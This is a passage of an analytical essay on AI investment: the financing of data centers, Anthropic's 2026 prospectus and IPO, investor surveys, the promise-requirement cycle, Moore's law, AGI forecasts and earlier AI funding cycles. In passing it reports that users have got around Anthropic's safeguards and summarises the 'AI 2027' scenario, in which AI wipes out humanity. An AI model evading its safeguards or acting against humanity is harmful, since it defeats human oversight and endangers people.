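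The $500 billion was money the companies planned to raise. By September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced sites for nearly 7 gigawatts of computing and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Much of the financing came site by site, from companies that had not been part of the original announcement. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl invested money, and the bank JPMorgan Chase lent a large part of the rest. Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI, sold $18 billion of bonds that September. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years. That is around $60 billion a year, when ChatGPT was bringing in a little over $12 billion a year.

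Banks and bondholders can't use the venture investor's reasoning, because they earn only their interest even if the borrower does brilliantly. A bank that lends for one year at 7 percent, and recovers nothing in a default, needs a better than 93 percent chance of repayment to break even on average. It will look at who has signed the lease and how much the building would sell for, and a 5 percent chance of superintelligence adds nothing to that assessment.

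The promise of AGI still matters indirectly to these lenders, even if they have never thought about it, because their repayment may depend on shareholders who believe in it. The loan at Abilene is safe if Oracle pays its rent, which is easier if OpenAI pays Oracle. OpenAI can pay five times its 2025 revenue only if sales grow very fast or shareholders keep giving it money. For those shareholders, a small chance of an enormous gain is a reason to invest.

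### Anthropic's prospectus

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. US law limits what it can claim there, so prospectuses are usually dry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is less dry than most. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's stated aim to "bring forth an age of miracles".

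The promise about health is more specific. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic expects AI to speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". The passage names cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. It has all three features of a promissory claim, and the request is unusually open because the passage comes from a document written to sell shares. The promise has no date, and the word "potentially" means that no result could prove it wrong.

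Anthropic offers some evidence in its prospectus, where it writes that Claude has discovered a "molecular machine" that might become a biotechnology tool, perhaps for editing genes. It hedges this claim suitably, using "might", "potential" and "perhaps" in one sentence. The discovery appears to be the CRISPR-like enzyme system that Mestre said his Copenhagen colleagues had already found.

Risks take up about 94 of the more than 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. Anthropic adds that its own safeguards are incomplete and that people have already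 got around them. It also lists more mundane risks. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and an estimated 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors, so his complaint is really that the public has no equivalent, and he would like companies to publish one. But Anthropic does admit that AI has unusually large effects on outsiders, good and bad, and that attending to them partly conflicts with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

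Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust generally chooses a majority of the directors. Ordinary shareholders can therefore do little to make the company prioritize either profit or finding cures.

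In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the most important link between AGI and the business is Anthropic's core plan of "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If he is right, anyone who buys the shares is relying on recursive self-improvement, whether or not they care about it, and the great benefits promised from AGI are a possible by-product.

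### How much of the spending depends on AGI?

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power supply. The largest cloud companies will spend about $700 billion on these assets in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to investors at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in a Chinese report, 董's *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建*. David Cahn puts 2026 spending on all AI infrastructure at $1.5 trillion. In *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI*, Parekh (2026) describes a Brookings Institution study that compares the build-out with railroads, electrification and highways. He writes that AI spending tops the railroads "on paper".

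Cahn has made the best-known case that this spending depends on AGI. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, written in the second half of 2025, he argued that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments companies were proposing for the next decade. At the time, people were talking about building 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centers. He thought the chance of AGI implied by companies' spending was rising, while the chance scientists gave it was falling because new models had improved less than people hoped and prominent researchers had pushed back their predicted dates for it.

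The scientific half of that argument is out of date, because the models of 2026 have solved famous problems in mathematics and Hassabis has moved his forecast for AGI closer. But Cahn's financial argument doesn't depend on how fast models improve, and the numbers have grown. Fernholz explains the method in *openai loses top exec fidji simo*. In 2023 Cahn took Nvidia's annual revenue of $50 billion from AI chips, added the cost of running data centers and a margin for their operators, and concluded that companies would have to earn $200 billion from AI to pay for it all. For the $1.5 trillion of 2026, he puts the revenue needed at $3 trillion.

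Anthropic's commitments are the clearest example. By Nolan's account of the amended prospectus, the company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or open to termination and that some payments run to 2045. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

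How much Anthropic must grow to keep its $895.4 billion in commitments depends on when the payments are due. Spread evenly over 19 years, they would come to $47 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic's current annual revenue of about $68 billion. Spread over six years, they would come to $149 billion a year, more than twice that revenue. The true schedule probably lies between these, so Anthropic needs a lot of growth to keep its commitments, but it doesn't obviously need AGI.

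Anthropic has been growing fast enough to make this believable. Much of the demand comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do other office work. The table shows its results through 2026, with first-quarter figures calculated from the half-year totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue (billion dollars) | Operating profit or loss (billion dollars) | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
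| First | 4.7 | −1.7 | −13% |
| Second | 11.6 | +1.0 | 19% |
| Third | 17.0 | −0.6 | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. The company blames its return to a loss mainly on computing power it bought under short-term contracts, which costs more than power from its multi-year deals. The adjusted margin leaves out employees' shares and charitable donations, so it makes the business look somewhat more profitable than it is. Growth also slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Even so, Anthropic is selling a product that exists, and in 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would ever make such sales.

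Advance orders for chips are limited evidence that the AI boom has real customers. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz says companies sell nearly every AI chip before it is made, whereas much of the optical fiber of the 1990s lay unused. His firm has just launched a fund for AI infrastructure, so he has an interest in the comparison. More importantly, an advance order shows only that a developer or cloud company expects demand, and that expectation could be wrong. The same is true of Anthropic's $895.4 billion, which is itself a set of advance orders.

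Existing profits pay for much of the rest. Meta can build data centers with its advertising revenue, without persuading anyone that superintelligence is near. Cahn excluded Microsoft and Amazon from his argument because they seemed to be aiming at wider use of today's models. He put Meta, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave among those going "all in". Beliefs about AGI may still influence spending from profits. Zuckerberg controls Meta and can spend its money according to his own beliefs about superintelligence, whatever other shareholders think.

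Rivalry could produce the same spending without any belief in AGI. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* asks readers to imagine controlling the only AI company in the world and being certain that AI will matter as much as the internet. Such a company would wait for revenue and learn from each data center before building the next. Real companies hurry because they fear their competitors. Capital expenditure is therefore not a reliable measure of confidence in AGI, since a company may build faster than it thinks wise because it thinks being late would be worse.

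### What investors said and did in November 2026

Professional investors had become uneasy by late 2026. Bank of America's monthly survey, published on November 17, covered 169 investors who together manage $461 billion. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that a record 38 percent thought companies were investing too much, and 52 percent expected a large AI cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. In *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), the financial site HedgeCo adds that only 16 percent wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020.

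*Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that investors most often named an AI bubble (34 percent) as the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. Asked where a credit crisis would probably start, 38 percent chose the bonds of the big AI cloud companies, which suggests that these companies no longer pay for everything out of profits.

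They had not given up on AI, though. The share holding more technology stock than usual still exceeded the share holding less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October, and only 3 percent expected a recession. Someone can also expect AGI and still think companies are overspending, for example because competition will pass the benefits to customers, as Nordhaus would predict.

Two days later, Anthropic began trading. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above that price. When the price moves this much, its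 level on any one day is a poor guide to what investors believe about the long run.

The offer price allows a rough calculation of what buyers had to believe. It valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If the shares eventually sell for 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic would need to earn $60 billion a year just to justify that price. That would require $200 billion in annual revenue at a profit margin of 30 percent, or $400 billion at a margin of 15 percent, which are three and six times the current rate.

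Anthropic grew twelvefold in a year, so it could plausibly reach $200 billion in revenue by selling better versions of its current products. Reaching $400 billion that way is harder to imagine, because that is more than 60 percent of the whole software market in Grady's briefing. To earn that much, Anthropic would probably have to take over a lot of work that companies now pay people to do. As sales forecasts rise from $200 billion to $400 billion, they gradually come to depend on something like a belief in AGI.

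### Do warnings of danger attract investors?

In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology but presents them as bad news instead of good. For example, a critic who warns that AI will soon take every job is repeating the sellers' account of how capable it is. Vinsel was mostly complaining about academics and journalists. Others have since applied the idea to AI developers, arguing that a company that warns its product might end civilization is also advertising how powerful the product is.

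In September 2026, just after insiders at Anthropic had publicly warned that AI might destroy humanity, Emily Peck asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit rating company S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). He answered "No", and said the question doesn't usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help. He reasoned that if AI is that powerful, buying it is no longer optional for companies and governments, because they need it to defend themselves. He said of the attention, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", meaning the tour on which a company presents itself to investors before selling shares.

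Singh's mechanism is plausible, especially for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same models. But he didn't point to an investor who bought because of a warning, and Sarma's answer suggests indifference more than attraction. Other people Peck spoke to saw drawbacks. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some of his peers feared the White House would react by taking a stake in the company, leaving other shareholders with less. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure like the faulty update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

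Anthropic's prospectus fits poorly with the criti-hype argument that fear of AI helps to sell shares. If it did, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize the dangers in the prospectus. Yet Mowshowitz finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine, and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The risk section is extraordinarily long, but that is weak evidence either way, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the list also covers the company's fight with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation, neither of which makes Claude sound powerful.

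Some warnings have also come from people who gave up their jobs. The State of AI, a newsletter, reports that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". It would be strange to call this marketing. A sincere warning can still make a company look impressive, but any effect on investors is then unintended, and the warning may be true regardless of its effect on the share price. On present evidence, talk of catastrophe has not put investors off, but this does not show that it attracts them.

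### Telling belief in AGI from ordinary expectations of revenue

The amount of money invested in AI can't show why people invest, because an investor who believes in AGI and one who believes in coding software may buy the same shares. Cases where these two investors should behave differently would be better evidence.

An AI company's bondholders need only enough revenue to cover the interest, whereas its shareholders also benefit from a very unlikely, very large success. If the company's shares rose sharply while its bonds stayed weak, investors would probably be paying for the small chance of that success. If both rose together, the more likely cause would be better prospects for ordinary sales.

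Changes in share prices on particular days could also help show whether investors are valuing AI companies' future abilities or their current sales. An AI's proof of a famous conjecture brings in almost no revenue, so if AI shares regularly jumped after such results, investors would seem to be valuing future abilities. Jumps after sales figures would suggest that current sales matter more to them. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can start to measure these reactions, and they could also measure reactions to warnings of danger. They would need many events, since other news also affects the price on any single day.

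Companies could settle part of the question by publishing how they divide their computing power between serving customers and training new models. Serving customers brings in revenue now, while training is mostly a bet on what the new models will be able to do later. Patel discusses a shift from serving to training as AI gets closer to improving itself. A developer that did far more training than it needed to keep up with its rivals would show that it seriously believed in AGI. But it would be hard to tell how much training it needed to keep up, since its rivals are training new models too.

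Interest rates offer a broader test of what markets expect from AI. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if markets expected AI to soon either make everyone rich or kill everyone, people would have less reason to save, and long-term inflation-adjusted interest rates would rise. Rates at the time were too low to suggest that markets expected either. The test is harder to apply now because AI companies are borrowing so heavily that their debts could push rates up even if beliefs about AGI stay the same. Patel's interview covers whether this borrowing could bankrupt some countries.

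The simplest way to estimate what the promise of AGI is worth would be to ask investors, but none of the reported questions in Bank of America's survey concerned the probability of AGI. A better survey would ask fund managers what they would pay for an AI company's shares if they knew that its models would never become much more capable than they are today. The difference between that figure and the market price would be a fair estimate of the promise's value. The question should avoid the term AGI, because by Grady's definition AGI already exists.

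## Do such promises bring about what they predict?

Anyone who bought Anthropic's new shares in November because they expected AGI also helped pay for the attempt to build it. If enough people do this, the expectation may come true partly because they held it. In the extreme case, belief alone is enough, as when a false rumor that a bank is failing leads its customers to withdraw their money and the bank then fails. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948.

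AGI can't come about in quite that way, because believing that a program can do a task doesn't make it able to. A promise about technology has to work more slowly, by attracting money and people to a problem that may not have a solution.

### The promise-requirement cycle

Harro van Lente described how this happens in the early 1990s, and he and Arie Rip developed the idea in 1998. They called it the promise-requirement cycle, and it has four steps:

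1. Somebody describes an opportunity, and enough other people accept it for the idea to seem worth pursuing.
2. The opportunity becomes a shared agenda. Funding agencies set up programs for it, and companies write it into their plans.
3. The agenda turns into tasks with specifications and deadlines. "Chips could hold twice as much" becomes "our next chip must hold twice as much by 1980". Rivals dare not neglect these tasks, even if they doubt the promise.
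4. Money and skilled people arrive, which makes success likelier. Any result, even a partial one, supports the next promise.

Because of step 3, the cycle can continue even when companies doubt that the technology will work. Suppose a company thinks a new technology has only a 20 percent chance of working. Joining the effort would cost $10 million, but missing out on a success would cost $100 million. Staying out has an expected cost of $20 million, so the company joins. Other companies then see one more firm that appears to believe in the technology.

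A promise also protects a project for a while, because people don't expect results until later. Audétat notes that the results can be far from the original promise, provided they convince funders to pay for another round. He also describes two ways this cycle breaks down. Some projects deliver what they promised but lose their funding because the results don't attract venture investors or threaten established interests. Others keep their funding without delivering a breakthrough, seemingly with no deadline. He thinks popularity explains part of the difference, since funders find it harder to abandon a promise that excites or frightens the public.

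### Moore's law

The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. According to a passage posted online under the names of Disco and van der Meulen (2009), the law held because the industry took such predictions as its standard and everyone tried to meet them. Laboratories planned their work around the predicted values and worked harder when a chip seemed likely to fall short. Firms used the law to decide whether to develop products that would need future chips, and governments paid subsidies to keep their own firms on schedule.

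According to Mollick (2006), Moore's prediction and the industry's record matched less neatly. In 1975 Moore changed the predicted rate from a doubling of components every year to a doubling about every two years, which reduced the predicted growth over a decade from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. The industry later settled at a doubling about every 26 months. Moore's partner Robert Noyce made the record look smoother in two popular articles in 1977, which reprinted Moore's graph without explaining that it showed only chips close to the technical limit. The graph showed no chips for 1965 to 1968 because no commercial chip had come close to that limit.

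Moore's 1965 prediction also came true before it could have had much influence. Moore told Mollick that even in 1975 he didn't think people were planning their businesses around his forecasts. If he was right, Moore's law became self-fulfilling only later, after it had gained a reputation for accuracy.

Mollick argues that foreign competition then did much to keep up the pace. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government spent $250 million on a joint research program with five electronics companies. Most American manufacturers tried ambitious new techniques for the next important product, a memory chip that could store about 64,000 bits, but they ran into trouble and fell behind schedule. In earlier years the whole generation of chips would have come out late, and the pace would have slowed. But the Japanese firms had improved an existing design, and they reached the market almost two years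 before most of the Americans. Firms that came late faced higher costs and falling prices, so none could afford to be late again.

The shared expectation set by Moore's law still mattered, because firms could use it to estimate how fast their rivals would move. But it could not have worked without competition, steady demand for memory, and laws of physics that allowed smaller components. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations*, an article about how badly innovators manage expectations, calls Moore's law a "magnificent exception", so the law should not be treated as typical of technological promises.

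The success of Moore's law also led people to apply it to things Moore had never discussed. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces its spread from the cost of making chips to the speed of processors, then to the economics of computing and even to social development. Each extension needed its own evidence, because the law's success with chips could not show that it held elsewhere.

### What belief can do, and what it can't

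Investors have to act on promises before anyone can verify them. Beckert's *What Makes an Imagined Future Credible?* (2024) starts from the premise that there are no future facts, so people who assess the future have to rely on accounts of it. Beckert had introduced the term "fictional expectations" in *Imagined futures* (2011) for the pictures of the future that guide investment, consumption and the use of money, and he developed the idea in the book *Imagined Futures* (2016).

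An expectation is "fictional" in this sense when an investor treats an imagined situation as real in order to make a decision, a little as a reader does with a novel. The expectation may still turn out to be true. Beckert also thinks this is a source of creativity in the economy, since people who could imagine only what the evidence already showed would build very little that was new. Calculation still relies on imagination. An investor can correctly work out the break-even probability for AGI, but the payoff used in that calculation is imagined.

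Actual fiction can have the same effect. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, although he told an interviewer ten years later that practical uses of atomic science might be centuries away. According to Audétat, the physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1933 after fleeing Germany, and it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that the Nazis must not get such a bomb first. The novel could influence events in this way only because a nuclear chain reaction turned out to be possible.

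A simple model shows the limit. Let *q* be the probability that an approach can work at all. If it can, suppose that spending an amount *m* brings success with probability 1 − e^(−*m*/*k*), where *k* measures how expensive the problem is. Then

chance of success = *q*(1 − e^(−*m*/*k*))

If *q* is 40 percent and *k* is $1 trillion, spending $1 trillion gives a 25 percent chance of success, $2 trillion gives 35 percent and $5 trillion gives just under 40 percent. No amount of spending raises the chance above 40 percent, and if *q* is zero, the chance stays at zero.

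Failure should also change people's minds. If investors have spent *m* and nothing has worked, the probability that the approach can work falls to

*q*e^(−*m*/*k*) / (1 − *q* + *q*e^(−*m*/*k*))

After $2 trillion without success, the probability drops from 40 percent to 8 percent. But an enthusiast can reply that the problem was always going to cost more. If *k* is $10 trillion, the same failure lowers the probability only to 35 percent. So people who never say how much their project should cost can remain confident after almost any disappointment and present each one as a reason to spend more.

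### The cycle behind AGI

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a result that played roughly the same role for language models as Moore's graph had for chips. They found that a model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as developers used more computing power, in proportion to computing power raised to about −0.05. Each tenfold increase therefore cut the error by about 11 percent. That is a small gain for a large expense, but developers could estimate it before they spent the money, which made it easy to base purchases on the forecast.

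Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. In 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more at a valuation of $300 billion, which Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest private funding round ever for a technology startup. The money paid for more computing power, and the models improved. Better models brought in customers and made the next forecast more believable, so companies placed larger orders. Competitors such as Google and Meta couldn't safely ignore this, whatever they thought about AGI.

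Warnings about AI have also helped attract investment, sometimes against the intentions of the people who gave them. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded a research institute in 2000 that soon devoted itself to preventing disasters from AI, and he now wants the world to stop building more powerful systems. According to an article in MIT Technology Review, people credit him with introducing the investor Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders. Thiel then became one of the company's first big backers. In 2023 Altman wrote, perhaps exaggerating to tease an opponent, that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else.

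The money very probably sped up progress, since computing power is expensive and using more of it brought real gains. It is much less clear how much of the money came because of promises about AGI. The promise of AGI funded the large models but not most of what made them possible. Researchers kept improving neural networks, the method behind today's models, through the 1990s and 2000s, when the method was unfashionable and money was short. They later trained these networks on graphics chips that video game players had paid for.

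Before paying for another round, funders of AGI ask for a better model or higher sales, not the cured diseases or lower emissions that developers promise the public. The AGI cycle can therefore work very well for AI capabilities while putting almost no pressure on anyone to deliver those benefits. People also use Kaplan's curve, like Moore's, to support claims about things it doesn't measure. It describes errors in predicting text, but they use it to support forecasts about intelligence, economic growth and the end of scarcity.

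### Forecasts that call for action

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that developers' computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms were each improving about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold combined. He argued that these trends had taken models from preschooler to bright high-school student level in four years, so a similar jump was likely by the end of 2027. He expected companies to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster by 2030. He also wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets much better and predicted that the US government would have to take charge of AGI development.

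The essay disclosed that Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that his fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47 percent in the first half of the year. So the essay has all the features of a promissory claim, though it also contains a dated forecast. The fund is some evidence that he believed what he wrote, because he stood to lose money if he was wrong. Its returns show that shares in the companies he chose went up, not that he was right about AGI. Buying existing shares doesn't directly fund data centers, but higher share prices make it easier for companies to raise money to build them.

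The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027" in April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes better at programming than the best people in early 2027, then speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States and China race ahead, and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, people slow AI development in time, and life becomes wonderful.

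Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted readers to help avoid the race they described, so their forecast could be self-defeating. If it had persuaded governments to slow AI development in 2025, it would not have come true on schedule, and critics could have called it a failure. It could also be self-fulfilling if officials who read it concluded that they had to beat China. Because the forecast could have either effect on different readers, its net effect is very hard to measure.

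After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who had hoped for a bigger improvement postponed their forecasts for AGI. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's central estimate was about 2030, and in December the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of programming roughly three years later than its earlier model had. MIT Technology Review compares such changes to the way believers in a conspiracy theory explain away a failed prophecy. That comparison is too harsh on the AI Futures Project, which published its reasoning and the size of the change. Good forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to evidence. A better test is whether the same forecaster also moves the date closer when the evidence points that way, and whether they said in advance what would change their mind.

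In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) objects more strongly, arguing that the exact dates and curves in "AI 2027" give an illusion of precision because they rest on doubtful assumptions. Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, adds that hopes and fears about AGI are both useful to people with something to sell. AI companies can ask for rules that burden smaller competitors, and defense contractors can point to the danger of losing to China.

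Both points are fair, but neither shows that AGI is far away. To argue that it is, Lindsay relies on the philosophical claim that computers don't care about anything and so can't exercise judgment. He put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". That estimate is as confident as anything in "AI 2027", with much less detail to check. He does define AGI strictly, as a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive area. A year of AI results in mathematics doesn't meet that definition, but it makes a probability near zero very hard to defend.

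### Are the promises too distant to check?

Ordinary hype about a product or discovery is brief. It makes people fear missing their chance, then fades when the results disappoint. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI has a more durable kind, which he calls deep hype. Its promises are about transforming civilization in the distant future, so nobody can check them now and they can keep attracting money for much longer.

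He attributes this durability to nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology itself, as people disagree about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Investors who want opposite things can therefore all find a version of AGI to support. Narrower technologies are less flexible. For example, a company that promises a better insulin has little room to reinterpret the promise if the drug fails.

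He argues that developers present AGI as near enough to justify urgent spending but too far away for anyone to say it has failed. Most of the forecasts he cites have dates, so they are a good way to test this. The table adds a few more forecasts.

| Forecast | What it said | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, 2011 | 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 | Open for two more years |
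| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" | Open for about a year |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | Open until the 2030s |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI possible as early as 2026 | Partly met, with mathematics far ahead of open-ended research |
| "AI 2027", April 2025 | AI better than the best programmers in early 2027 | Due within months |
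| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that work out new insights in 2026 | True, at least in mathematics |

These forecasts have not been repeatedly pushed back. Legg's has stayed the same for fifteen years and still looks reasonable. Hassabis has moved his date closer, and Altman's forecast for 2026 came true on time. Within about a year, people will be able to check two of the most famous forecasts in the table, though they will argue about the definition of AGI.

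Belsunces Gonçalves also suggests that changes in forecasts often reflect funding cycles and competition, but he doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. The postponements after GPT-5 don't fit this explanation well, since a later date makes it harder to raise money. His claim that AGI rests on speculation and finance rather than scientific progress was easier to believe in 2025, when he wrote it, than it is now.

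The concept of deep hype fits the promised benefits much better. Hassabis's promise about the galaxy, Altman's promise of abundance and the promised end of all disease are set far in the future or have no date, and progress in AI research isn't evidence for or against them. Deep hype may even become stronger when models improve quickly, because each success makes promises that nobody can yet test seem more credible.

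### Earlier cycles

People have made large promises about AI since it got its name. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues applied for money to study how machines could use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. The Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500. Later promises attracted more money. The table compares four AI cycles with the best-known case from biology.

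| Promise | Money | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs | A few million dollars a year from the US military during the 1960s | A computer beat the chess champion in 1997, and another solved a known open problem in algebra in 1996 | Almost 30 years for chess and mathematics; the psychology prediction failed |
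| British and American AI researchers, 1950s and 1960s: automatic translation and versatile robots | Modest public grants in Britain, more in the United States | The Lighthill report of 1973, followed by deep cuts in Britain | About 50 years for good translation; versatile robots are still rare |
| Expert systems, early 1980s: software that gives specialists' advice | More than $1 billion a year from companies by 1985 | Real savings in narrow jobs, then a collapse from 1987 | More than 30 years for advice on almost any subject, from a different method |
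| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982: computers that reason, converse and translate | About $400 million of public money over ten years | Working machines that hardly anyone wanted to buy | About 30 years after the project ended, from a different method |
| The Human Genome Project, 1990: a full human DNA sequence and, later, new treatment for most diseases | About $3 billion, mostly public | The sequence in 2003, and effective new treatments for some diseases | None for the main sequence; more than 20 years and counting for most diseases |

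Simon and Newell's programs had already proved theorems in logic, but they wrongly assumed that methods which worked on small problems would keep working on large ones. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, so a computer that considers every possibility *d* moves ahead has to examine about 30^*d* positions. That is 900 positions for two moves, 810,000 for four and about 656 billion for eight. A computer 1,000 times as fast could look only about two moves further ahead. If speed doubles every two years, a 1,000-fold increase takes about 20 years.

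Programmers found ways to skip hopeless moves, but IBM's Deep Blue still had to examine around 200 million positions a second to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, using hardware that did not exist in 1968. In that sense, the growth in computing power described by Moore's law fulfilled Simon and Newell's promise. Simon went further in 1965, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. This is close to a promise of AGI by 1985.

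By then funders had lost patience with AI once. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. He reported in 1973 that no part of it had produced the major impact researchers had promised, and he blamed the explosion in the number of possibilities a program must consider, as in chess. Britain then stopped supporting AI research at all but a few universities. Lighthill was right about the methods of his time, though he was too pessimistic about what might replace them.

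American funders also cut back, and one case resembles Audétat's description of results that go unrewarded. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for a five-year program on speech recognition. In 1976 a system from Carnegie Mellon University met the program's main target, recognizing sentences built from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but the agency declined to fund the next stage.

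Funding for AI returned in the 1980s because of expert systems, in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as hundreds or thousands of rules. The best-known one checked customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. But each new job needed its own rules, experts had to keep revising them, and the software failed badly on cases that nobody had foreseen. Many companies had also bought special computers to run AI programs. Around 1987 ordinary desktop machines became powerful enough to replace them, which ruined their makers and ended a market worth about half a billion dollars. The same growth in computing power, known as Moore's law, had helped another AI promise come true.

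The Fifth Generation project shows the third step of the cycle clearly. Japan had just won much of the market for memory chips, so other governments took its plan seriously before the project had produced anything. Britain responded with a £350 million program, and the US Defense Department with one that cost about $1 billion over the decade. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American researcher in expert systems, co-wrote a book in 1983 warning that Japan might take over the computer industry. He had co-founded two companies that sold expert systems. Like Aschenbrenner forty years later, he made a forecast and warned about a foreign rival while holding a financial stake.

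The rivals together spent several times as much as Japan but still didn't get computers that could hold a conversation. Japan had chosen programs that reason by formal logic, running on many processors at once. The engineers built the machines, but the approach didn't work for ordinary language. In the model above, *q* was close to zero for this method, even though the goal was achievable.

People in the field call the two slumps, in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, "AI winters". In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) draws on historical research and interviews with 25 British AI specialists to argue that the name is misleading, because AI is a bundle of applications, many of which continued to improve while funding was low. The name also suggests a season that is bound to return, whereas each slump had its own causes, including academic rivalries and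 international politics. Galanos prefers to say that hype moves from one social group to another. Many of the specialists admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding, even though they worried that hype would harm their research.

### What happened after the genome

The Human Genome Project is the most useful comparison for promises about health because its scientists did what they said they would do. They finished the main sequence in 2003, two years early, although the last 8 percent took until 2022. The medical promises were much larger. When President Clinton announced a first draft in June 2000, he said it would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases.

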